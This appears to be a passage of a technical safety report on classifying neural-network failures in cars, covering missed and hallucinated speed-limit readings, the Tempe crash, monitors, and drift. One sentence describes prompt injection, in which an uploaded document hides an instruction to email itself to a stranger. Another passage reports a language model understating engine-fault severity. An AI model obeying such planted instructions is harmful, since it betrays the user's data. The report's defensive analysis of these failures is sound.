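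Researchers nevertheless often assume independence, because it makes the calculation possible. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) assumes it when estimating how many images a network needs to detect a person. Salay and colleagues do the same for a network that detects cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In their tests, the network missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes. They raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. They then calculated a probability of about 1 in 87,000 that the network would miss the car at least 14 times, the number needed for a crash, in an approach lasting 55 frames.

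They concede that this calculation is appropriate only for typical cars. If the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss that car in every later frame too. If one stopped car in 10,000 is unusual in this way, those cars alone would add 1 in 10,000 to the probability, almost nine times the calculated figure.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) offers a sensible default for networks that overestimate distances. Unless engineers have strong arguments against it, they should assume that an error in one frame makes the same error more likely in the next, and show that the car is still safe. The same reasoning applies to missed signs.

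In simulations of one car following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the duration of periods without detection affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection. A car with a poor detection rate could still avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, recommend defining hazardous patterns of errors over time, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. For the sign reader, the hazardous pattern is producing no reading the whole time a sign is in view.

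### Safeguards that cause loss of function

A monitor meant to catch these problems can also cause loss of function. Suppose a monitor checks the sign reader ten times a second and wrongly rejects 1% of good outputs. It will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 times an hour. If each alarm switches off the speed control, few drivers will keep using the feature.

To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor could wrongly reject no more than one output in 36 million. It is easier to require several alarms in a row before the monitor trips. If three are required and false alarms are independent, the monitor trips falsely about once every 28 hours, but it reacts to a real problem 0.2 seconds later. False alarms, like missed signs, are unlikely to be independent, because low sun could easily disturb a hundred checks in a row.

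*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines this arrangement in aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex function and can disconnect it. The paper points out that the design implicitly treats loss of function as less of a concern than a wrong output. That is probably right for a cruise control with an attentive driver, but it may be wrong for automatic emergency braking, because a monitor that rejects a correct detection of a pedestrian also prevents the car from braking.

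### The Tempe crash

Concern about false alarms influenced the design of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 71 km/h at night, with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software recorded:

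| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
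| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car travelled more than 100 metres between the first detection and the impact, and at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 28 metres to stop once the brakes were fully on.

But every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without them, the software treated an unknown object as stationary and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

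By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After that, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at about 63 km/h. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

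An analyst who had written only "network fails to detect pedestrian" in the worksheet would have found no failure here. It is better to take each function in turn:

- **Detecting an object** did not fail.
- **Classifying it** was an unintended function, under the rule already adopted for misread speed limits. The software reported a vehicle and a bicyclist where there was a pedestrian.
- **Predicting its path** was a loss of function. The required output, a path crossing the car's lane, was missing, and the omission was silent because "stationary" and "along the next lane" are both valid predictions.
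- **Emergency braking** was also a loss of function, this time because the software's own safeguard and braking rules withheld it.

"Loss of function" is a better category for the prediction than "delayed response". The software did eventually place her in the car's lane, but by then the car could not have stopped, and under the worksheet's definition an output that arrives too late to be of use is missing. An analyst who also wants a row for late predictions would have a good case.

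About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A human fallback is much less dependable if the human has to notice the loss of function without help.

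### Controls and what they fail to catch

**Heartbeat checks** are timers that raise an alarm if a computer does not send its regular message. They detect a crash or a loss of power, but not a missed sign, because the network still sends its messages on time. They also fail to detect that a network keeps receiving the same frozen image, unless each message includes the time the camera took the image and the receiver checks that time.

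Monitors that look for unusual inputs may not detect a freeze either. Scholz and colleagues tested four of them on a network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor. They blanked or froze the network's inputs for a few time steps in 1% of the data, and none of the monitors detected it. This did little harm, because over 95% of the network's estimates stayed within the permitted 3 degrees. The harm would be greater if a sign-reading network's input froze on an image of an empty road, because the network would miss any sign that appeared during the freeze.

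A second sensor can catch what the first one misses. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example with a camera, a lidar and a radar, in which the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the limited data, the team estimates their miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To demonstrate such a low probability without using knowledge of the design, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

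This reduction again depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray made two of the sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the combined probability would be ten times as high. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that redundancy can also fail when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. By that standard, adding a radar to the sign reader provides no redundancy, because a radar cannot read the digits. A digital map is a better second source, though it may not include temporary speed limits at roadworks.

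Another approach compares successive images. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the apparent motion between images to check whether detections of a pedestrian are consistent over time, and flags likely misses with few false alarms. This should help when the network detects a pedestrian and then misses them for a few images. However, it relies on earlier detections, so it offers little protection for somebody the network has never detected.

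**A simpler fallback** takes over when the main function fails. In the design Fenn and colleagues describe, the main function has to recognise that its output is missing or wrong, suspend itself and alert the backup. They found limited evidence that neural networks can do this. Aircraft engineers may develop the main function to the strictest standard and the backup to a lower one, but Fenn and colleagues suggest that they could do the reverse when the main function is a neural network. This would make the backup more trustworthy, but it would still need something to trigger it.

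The alternative is a fallback that runs all the time. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance, so the real results might have been worse.

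It also helps if the fallback differs from the main function. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) ran three driving systems through the same simulated scenarios and found times when some had difficulty while others did not. But two channels can still miss the same things. In tests reported in *The Safety Shell* (2023), collisions increased in two-channel designs when both channels perceived the surroundings incorrectly. A more restrictive design became unavailable in every test in which an object remained in front of the car, so its extra caution led to more loss of function.

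**A safe state** is a condition in which the system does not need the lost function. For the sign reader, this could mean holding the speed and asking the driver to take over, as already suggested for an "unknown". The BMW system has no driver watching the road, so it may slow down, ask the driver to take over or carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. None of these responses begins until something detects the loss. Holding 80 km/h is also unsafe if the missed sign marked the entrance to a village.

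### The worksheet row

The silent omission deserves the most detailed row in the worksheet, because the sign reader gives no indication that it has missed a sign. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate the conditions that cause a miss from those that make it dangerous. An unusual sign belongs under causes because it can lead to a miss. A wet road belongs under effects because it makes speeding more dangerous without affecting the camera's view of the sign.

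| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | F2. Report the limit |
| Category | Loss of function: silent omission |
| Deviation | The car passes a valid 50 sign, the network reports "no sign" throughout, and no new limit has arrived 2.0 seconds later |
| Possible causes | A type of sign that is rare in the training data; unusual lighting; an image that freezes on its way to the network |
| Effects | The car continues at 80 km/h. Under hard braking it needs about 35 metres to stop instead of 14, and more on a wet road. If the missed limit is higher than the old one, the car merely stays slow |
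| Detection or containment | Comparison with a digital map; an attentive driver. A heartbeat check does not detect it |
| Recommended design change | If the map shows a lower limit and no reading arrives, slow down and tell the driver. Check the age of every image. In tests, count signs missed in every image, separately for each type of sign |
| Hazard level | Open until the team has rated severity and frequency |

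## Unintended function: hallucinated outputs

The textbook example of an unintended function is an actuator that moves without a command, such as a brake that clamps while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. Engineers can detect this by comparing the command with the movement. They cannot make the same comparison for a neural network, because it runs on every image whether or not there is anything to report. For the sign reader, the equivalent of a command is a sign beside the road, and the network is usually the only component that detects signs.

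The closest match to the uncommanded brake is a phantom object. The network reports a pedestrian on an empty road and the car brakes, perhaps in front of somebody following too closely. A language model, which is a network that learns from text and produces text, can similarly invent a fact. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to write hazard analyses, and the tool's list of its own hazards includes "a fabricated or misapplied safety standard". Some language models can also operate other software, so they can take an action nobody requested. The tool's list includes one possible cause, "untrusted input processed as instruction". For example, an uploaded document might contain a hidden instruction to email the document to a stranger.

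### One word for several failures

Phantom objects and invented facts are both called hallucinations, but authors disagree about what else counts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, which is an intrinsic hallucination. When asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates. The paper also mentions a common alternative definition, which is content that neither the training data nor the prompt supports, so a lucky guess also counts as a hallucination.

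Automotive researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas et al., 2026) studies vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It lists phantom objects, overlooked objects and refusals to process an image as hallucinations, and in its measurements it counts any mismatch between the model's list of objects and a human's, including a wrong number of cars. An earlier paper from the same group, *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), uses the word inconsistently. Its abstract includes missed road users, but its analysis calls these "overlooks" and keeps "hallucinations" for things that are not there.

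Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, go furthest. They borrow a definition from psychology, a perception "without corresponding environmental stimuli" that is as forceful and clear as a real one. Their six types nevertheless include missed vehicles, blind regions, two kinds of position error and late data. A missed vehicle is the reverse of their definition, since the stimulus is there and the perception is not. The breadth suits their purpose, which is to test how a car's controller copes with a distorted picture of the road, whatever distorted it. It does not suit a worksheet, because their types fall into all four failure categories:

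| Output | Who counts it as a hallucination | Failure category |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact | Kalai and colleagues | Unintended function |
| A pedestrian on an empty road | All three driving papers | Unintended function |
| No report of a pedestrian who is there | Mahawatta Dona and colleagues; Nascimento and colleagues | Loss of function |
| A refusal to process the image | Mahawatta Dona and colleagues | Loss of function |
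| A real car in the wrong position | Nascimento and colleagues | Degraded performance |
| A correct picture of the road, too late | Nascimento and colleagues | Delayed response |

An analyst who writes only "hallucination" in the worksheet has not chosen a category. The word can also make it harder to tell a failure from its cause. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists both hallucination and shortcut learning (relying on a misleading feature, such as snow behind a bear) as model failures. In this report's terms, shortcut learning is a fault and a hallucination is a failure it might cause, so they belong in different columns.

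### Where to file a wrong speed limit

Suppose a car passes a 30 sign and the network reports 80. In Campean and colleagues' grid, this is a partial function if the output arrives on time, but an unintended function if it arrives early or late. It is hard to see why the timing should change how the misreading is classified.

Other schemes classify the error differently. In SHARD the guide word is "value", while in the mammography robot analysis it would be "commission". *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) separates "incompleteness", where a function is partly executed, from "incorrectness", where it is executed incorrectly. That is tidier than calling the 80 partial, but "incorrectness" could easily become the kind of catch-all that Pumfrey complained about. The eight guide words in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with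 Generative AI* (2024) include "unintended", "more", "less" and "inverted", but none for a wrong category. An analyst could file the 80 under "more", which at least records that the error is in the dangerous direction, but this would not work for a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. Nascimento and colleagues group wrong labels with phantom objects.

Most of this disagreement arises because analysts ask different versions of the same question. If the analyst asks whether the scene warranted any output, the answer is yes, because there was a sign, and the 80 is an incorrect response to it. If the analyst asks whether the scene warranted an output of 80, the answer is no. The worksheet uses the second, stricter version because the cruise control receives only the number and will accelerate to 80 whether the network misread a sign or hallucinated one.

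If a network reads a 30 speed limit sign as 80, its output has both a missing 30 and an unwanted 80, which the formula used by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues would count as two errors. To avoid counting one event twice, the analyst should choose the category that explains what the receiving system does. If the car accelerates to 80, the error is an unintended function, because the car would have kept to its old limit if the 30 had only been missing.

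The other addition keeps wrong measurements, such as a distance of 41 metres instead of 40, under degraded performance. Nothing in the scene supports the figure of 41, but it would be silly to call every small inaccuracy an unintended function.

Some harder cases show how the rule works:

| Case | Did anything in the scene call for this output? | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The network reads an "80" sticker on the back of a lorry | No. The digits are real, but they set no limit for the car | Unintended function |
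| The network reads a 50 sign for the exit lane while the car stays on the motorway | No, although the European test might accept the reading | Unintended function |
| A frozen image makes the network report an old 50 sign a kilometre later | No | Unintended function |
| The network reports one pedestrian as two | Only for one of them | Unintended function, for the extra pedestrian |
| An insect on the lens appears as a giant object beside the car | No, but the image did not accurately show the road | A failure in the camera's rows |
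| Snow hides the digits and the network reports 30, which happens to be right | Yes | No failure of F2, but a fault to investigate |

The insect example is a real case from Nascimento and colleagues, in which software stitched the image of a fly on a rear camera into a view of the car's surroundings. The lucky guess of 30 is the most awkward case because the output was right, but the network should have answered "unknown", and its next guess may be wrong. A test that only compares outputs with correct answers would count this guess as a success.

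### Why networks guess

Guessing is central to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations in language models. Developers usually build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text which strings of words are likely. In post-training, developers adjust it to give better answers.

Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper generalises the argument by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a judge by calling a statement valid when its probability exceeds a threshold. If the resulting judgements are often wrong, the model must also produce many errors.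 In simplified notation, the result is:

e ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here e is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and m is the share of its judgements that are wrong when half the statements are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, counting only plausible ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small.

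A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is negligible, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong. Birthdays are difficult because no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

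Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Post-training could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure, but often does not, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers score models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

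"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be before answering and penalising wrong answers accordingly. For a confidence target t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, which is worse than abstaining. The paper proves its result about pretraining mathematically. Its claim about scoring has weaker support, since it rests on incentives and a survey of benchmarks rather than on an experiment that trained the same model under both scoring rules.

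The sign reader's worksheet has the same flaw as the benchmarks. F4 measures the share of limits that the network reports correctly, so an "unknown" lowers it by as much as a wrong limit does. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 signs, the network without a threshold gave 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones, while the cautious network gave 950 and 2. F4 is therefore higher for the network that guesses, at 99% against 95%. If each right limit earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 9, the cautious network scores higher, with 932 points against 900. The two networks score the same when the penalty is 5 points, so the team has to decide whether a wrong limit does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good.

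The birthday argument applies less well to signs, because the digits on a sign follow a pattern. Two other causes in the paper fit better. The first is a model that has not learned the pattern well enough, which a better model can fix. For example, DeepSeek-R1, which spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter before answering, reliably counts one D. The second is an input unlike the training data, such as an unfamiliar type of electronic sign.

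### Why plausible errors pass ordinary checks

Engineers have long used range checks to reject impossible sensor values and plausibility checks to reject unlikely changes. A disconnected temperature sensor might read −273 °C or jump 40 degrees in a second. These checks work because broken hardware often produces obviously wrong values.

A hallucinated speed limit can look like a real one. A false reading of 80 passes a filter that rejects values that are not legal speed limits, it arrives on time, and a change from 50 to 80 is normal at the edge of a town. The problem is worse in text, where Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn", and a reader may take the detail as a sign of knowledge. A checker trained on the same data as the model may not help much, since the facts it cannot check are likely to be the ones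 the model gets wrong.

### Asking vision-language models to check themselves

One popular method instead tests for consistency by asking a model the same question several times, on the theory that true statements are more likely to recur than invented ones. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tried this on 500 images from 20 drives in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from American roads. Three models each described every image three times in short sentences. People judged whether each sentence was correct and compared them with the dataset's labels for road users. The researchers then had each model check whether its other descriptions of the image supported each sentence.

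| Model | Correct sentences | Descriptions without a wrong sentence | Misses against the labels | Wrong sentences that passed the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 97.1% | 22.0% | 59.1% |
| MiniCPM-V | 94.8% | 88.0% | 74.4% | No usable figure |
| LLaVA | 85.6% | 71.9% | 43.6% | 74.9% |

The self-check let most wrong sentences through and rejected 8.6% of GPT-4o's correct sentences and 11.2% of LLaVA's. It can miss an error that the model repeats. LLaVA tended to add parking meters and fire hydrants to streets that had none, and if it adds a parking meter to all three descriptions, the descriptions will agree.

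The figures may be unreliable for several reasons. GPT-4o's published percentages imply only about 22 wrong sentences out of some 5,000. MiniCPM-V's self-check results match its label results to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. Its high rate of misses may be partly due to the decision to discard sentences of more than 50 characters, because MiniCPM-V tends to write long ones. The human judges agreed with one another only 50% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of descriptions.

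Mahawatta Dona and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by asking for a plain list of objects. They used 1,000 daytime images from Boston in the nuScenes dataset, and two people labelled the cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The average mismatch in the table is phantom and overlooked objects as a share of all the objects that either the model or the people listed.

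| Model | Perfect lists | Phantom objects | Overlooked objects | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 1,418 | 2,862 | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 154 | 2,123 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 252 | 1,591 | 41.0% |

GPT-4.5-preview has the lowest average mismatch of the three models. But it produced 64% more phantom objects than GPT-4o, so an engineer mainly worried about unnecessary braking would prefer GPT-4o. A single hallucination rate doesn't show this difference, which is a practical reason to treat loss of function and unintended function separately.

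The study also repeated the consistency check, with LLaVA listing the objects five times and GPT-4o comparing the lists. The check caught 305 of 310 bad answers but also rejected 633 of 690 good ones. Since it rejected 93.8% of all answers, rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 291 of the bad ones. In a car, this monitor would prevent almost all unintended outputs, but only by blocking almost all outputs. The study doesn't explain why 92.2% of LLaVA's answers contain a mistake in the table of results by model, but only 31% do in the consistency check.

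The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a carmaker would get today. The weakness of the consistency check is more likely to persist, because a better model can still repeat its own mistakes.

### Engine faults that a language model played down

Language models may also interpret the outputs of other networks. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, tested this on NASA's simulated data of gradual jet engine wear. A small network calculated an anomaly score from the sensor readings. When the calculated risk crossed a threshold, the system prompted a language model for a diagnosis, including the problem's severity.

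Wang scored 1,600 diagnoses with a fixed rubric. A diagnosis earned a quarter of a point for each of four things: at least two numerical sensor readings, a list of key indicators, a severity consistent with the anomaly score, and a valid confidence value. Of the 1,600, 92.9% scored at least 0.75, which Wang counts as good. Among the 113 that scored less, 97 lacked numerical evidence, 99 had the wrong severity, and many had both problems. The severity mistake was typically to rate an anomaly low or medium when its anomaly score was above 2.0. Wang classes 20 cases as safety-critical because they could hide a failing component, but describes them in the same terms as the 99, so it is unclear how they differ.

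The number of understated anomalies could be higher, because the failure analysis covers only diagnoses that scored below 0.75. A diagnosis with the wrong severity can still score 0.75 if it meets the other three criteria, and about 615 diagnoses scored exactly 0.75. Higher confidence did not indicate higher quality in a comparison of the two language models. Llama-3.1-8B reported a confidence of 0.81 and scored 0.875 on the rubric, while MiniMax-M2.5 reported 0.69 and scored 0.960.

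An anomaly that the model understates is also hard to classify under the rule. The engine data didn't support a rating of "low", which suggests an unintended function. But a mechanic who reads "low" does nothing, just as if no warning had arrived. If the model's job is to warn people, loss of function is therefore the better category. An overstated anomaly would be an unintended function, since it might ground a healthy aircraft.

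Wang suggests three safeguards: escalate automatically when the anomaly score is high and the diagnosis is mild, ask again when a diagnosis cites fewer than two numbers, and send the worst-scoring diagnoses to a person. These safeguards are sensible but untested. Automatic escalation relies entirely on the anomaly score, so it cannot catch a problem that the small network has also missed.

### Controls for the sign reader

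Checking the network's output against a digital map can reveal speed limits the network hallucinated as well as ones it missed. When the two disagree, however, the car needs a rule for choosing between them. Always using the lower limit would prevent most speeding, but it would also make the car brake whenever the network hallucinated a limit of 30 on a motorway.

Another control is grounding, which ties an output to evidence that something else can check. Language models can search for documents before they answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. They add that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that searching may not help with mistakes such as miscounted letters. The sign reader could pass on the part of the image where it found the sign, and the tracking software could then check that the sign grows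 from image to image as a fixed object would. This should reject a sticker on a lorry travelling at the car's speed, but not the sign for the exit lane, because that sign is real.

Limits on permissions restrict the effects of hallucinations that get through. Suppose the network hallucinates a 30 km/h limit while the car is travelling at 80 km/h. If the cruise control may brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car will slow to about 30 km/h in two seconds. If engineers cap its braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car will still be travelling at about 66 km/h after two seconds, and both its driver and the one behind will have time to react. However, the cap increases the distance needed to slow for a genuine 30 km/h sign from about 30 metres to about 106, so the network has to read the sign much earlier. The cap should apply only to speed-limit changes, not to emergency braking.

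For a language model, the equivalent is to let it draft an email but not send it, or to require a person's approval before it deletes anything. This works only if the person reads what they approve, and a fluent, confident request is unlikely to make them more careful. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as one of the conditions that affect whether people detect technical failures.

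### The worksheet rows

The two rows for a wrong limit, one for each direction of error, appear side by side for comparison.

| Column | Limit too high | Limit too low |
|---|---|---|
| Function | F2. Report the limit | F2. Report the limit |
| Category | Unintended function | Unintended function |
| Deviation | The car passes a valid 30 sign and the network reports 80 on time | The limit is 80, no sign for a lower one applies, and the network reports 30 |
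| Possible causes | A 3 that resembles an 8 in poor light; an unfamiliar type of sign; training or tests that give no credit for "unknown" | A sign for the exit lane; a number on a lorry; an old image that the computer processes again |
| Effects | The car accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 zone. Under hard braking it then needs about 35 metres to stop instead of 5 | The car brakes sharply on a fast road, and the vehicle behind may hit it |
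| Detection or containment | Comparison with a digital map; an attentive driver. A filter for illegal limits does not detect it, and the network's own confidence may not | The same, but the driver may notice only once the car brakes |
| Recommended design change | Do not raise the speed unless the map agrees or the driver confirms. In tests, penalise a wrong limit more than an "unknown" | Cap braking for a new limit at 2 metres per second squared. Check that the sign moves through the images like a fixed object and applies to the car's lane |
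| Hazard level | Open until the team has rated severity and frequency | Open until the team has rated severity and frequency |

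## Degraded performance: drift after deployment

A neural network's performance can decline after deployment because the world, the sensors or the users change. Engineers call this drift. For example, authorities redesign signs, a garage fits a replacement camera with slightly different colours, or owners drive to countries that the engineers never considered. The network itself doesn't wear out like a brake pad, whose remaining material a mechanic can measure. Unless somebody changes its weights, it will give the same output for the same image after 14 years as on the day the car left the factory.

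Replacing a neural network with a fresh copy does not correct its mistakes, whereas a new pad of the same design restores a worn brake. Mileage also does not predict the network's decline. If a car spends two years in a garage, its sign reader may do worse afterwards because the signs outside have changed, even though its brake pads have not worn.

### Data drift, concept drift and changed frequencies

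Let x be an input, such as an image of a sign, and y the correct output. The joint probability p(x, y) describes how often each image occurs together with each correct answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that predicts students' answers, factors it in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often an image occurs, and p(y | x) is the probability that a given limit is correct for that image. In the other version, p(y) is how often a limit is the correct answer, and p(x | y) describes what signs with that limit look like. Each type of drift starts with a change in one factor:

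| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | Authorities install more electronic signs, which the network reads badly. A 50 still means 50 |
| Concept drift | p(y \| x) | p(x) | A country lowers the limit that a town's name sign implies from 50 to 30. The sign looks the same, but the correct answer is new |
| Changed outcome frequency, or label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | Towns turn many 50 streets into 30 streets. The 30 signs look as they always did, but there are more of them |

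A change in how often each sign appears also affects the other factors. Suppose a blurred image could equally well show a 30 or an 80. If both signs are equally common, the probability that 30 is correct is 50%. If 30 signs become three times as common as 80 signs, that probability rises to 75%, but a network with fixed weights will still give each sign 50%. The change makes almost no difference when the image is clear.

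The terms vary between authors. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), "virtual drift" for a change in p(x), and "real drift" for a change in p(y | x). Actual events can also be hard to classify. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives new laboratory instruments as an example of data drift and updated treatment guidelines as an example of concept drift. But if a new instrument reads 10% higher for the same blood, the same reading now indicates a different patient condition, so p(y | x) has changed too. An analyst should describe the event in the worksheet rather than rely on the label.

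### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A new traffic law that takes effect overnight causes sudden drift. If authorities replace old signs one at a time over five years, the old and new designs coexist while the share of new ones grows. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls this gradual drift. It uses "incremental drift" only for cases where the process that produces the data changes slightly at every step, as when sunlight slowly fades the red ring on every sign. Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, as the seasons do. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud that peaks every year around Black Friday.

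Sudden drift is usually the easiest to notice. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the model raised 43% more alerts, and its operators temporarily switched it off. Slow drift does not show up in a comparison with the previous week, because performance was nearly as bad then, so the team has to compare current performance with performance at the time of approval. For recurring drift, the best comparison is with the same season a year earlier. If snow lowers the sign reader's accuracy every January, a comparison with the previous July will raise an alarm every winter.

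### When the supplier replaces the model

A model's weights can change after deployment. Many companies use language models that run on a supplier's computers, where the supplier can change the model at any time. The supplier might retrain the model, compress it, edit its standing instructions or send some requests to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see without corresponding public disclosure.

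Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. No developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in the safety documents.

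*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measures how often language models served through APIs change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint is one provider's copy of one model. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared adjacent windows of 24 readings and flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

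The method detects a change but does not show whether the model got worse, and it cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. No provider confirmed a change. The check costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year, so a company could run it all the time and use it to decide when to repeat more expensive tests.

Quality can also fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around its models. On 4 March, engineers reduced how long the programming assistant reasoned by default, because long waits made it seem frozen. On 26 March, they introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, they told it to keep its answers short, which contributed to worse code. In later tests, that instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

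The changes affected different users at different times. At first, the company found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the same difficulty with infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025. The March change also shows that fixing one hazard on a worksheet can cause another, because the engineers degraded performance by reducing a delay.

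A carmaker is in a similar position if its camera supplier can update the sign reader remotely. The contract should require notice of every change, and the network should send its version number with each speed limit so that engineers can match a fall in accuracy to an update.

### A measure, a window and a threshold

Campean and colleagues are right that a single categorical output cannot degrade. F4 therefore covers many signs, over which the share of correct outputs can fall. To record this kind of failure, the worksheet needs a measure, a window over which to count and a threshold for action.

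The choice of measure can decide whether there appears to be a decline at all. Consider a network that flags chest X-rays showing a certain disease. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of the X-rays that show the disease. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged. The disease then becomes rarer:

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
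|---|---|---|
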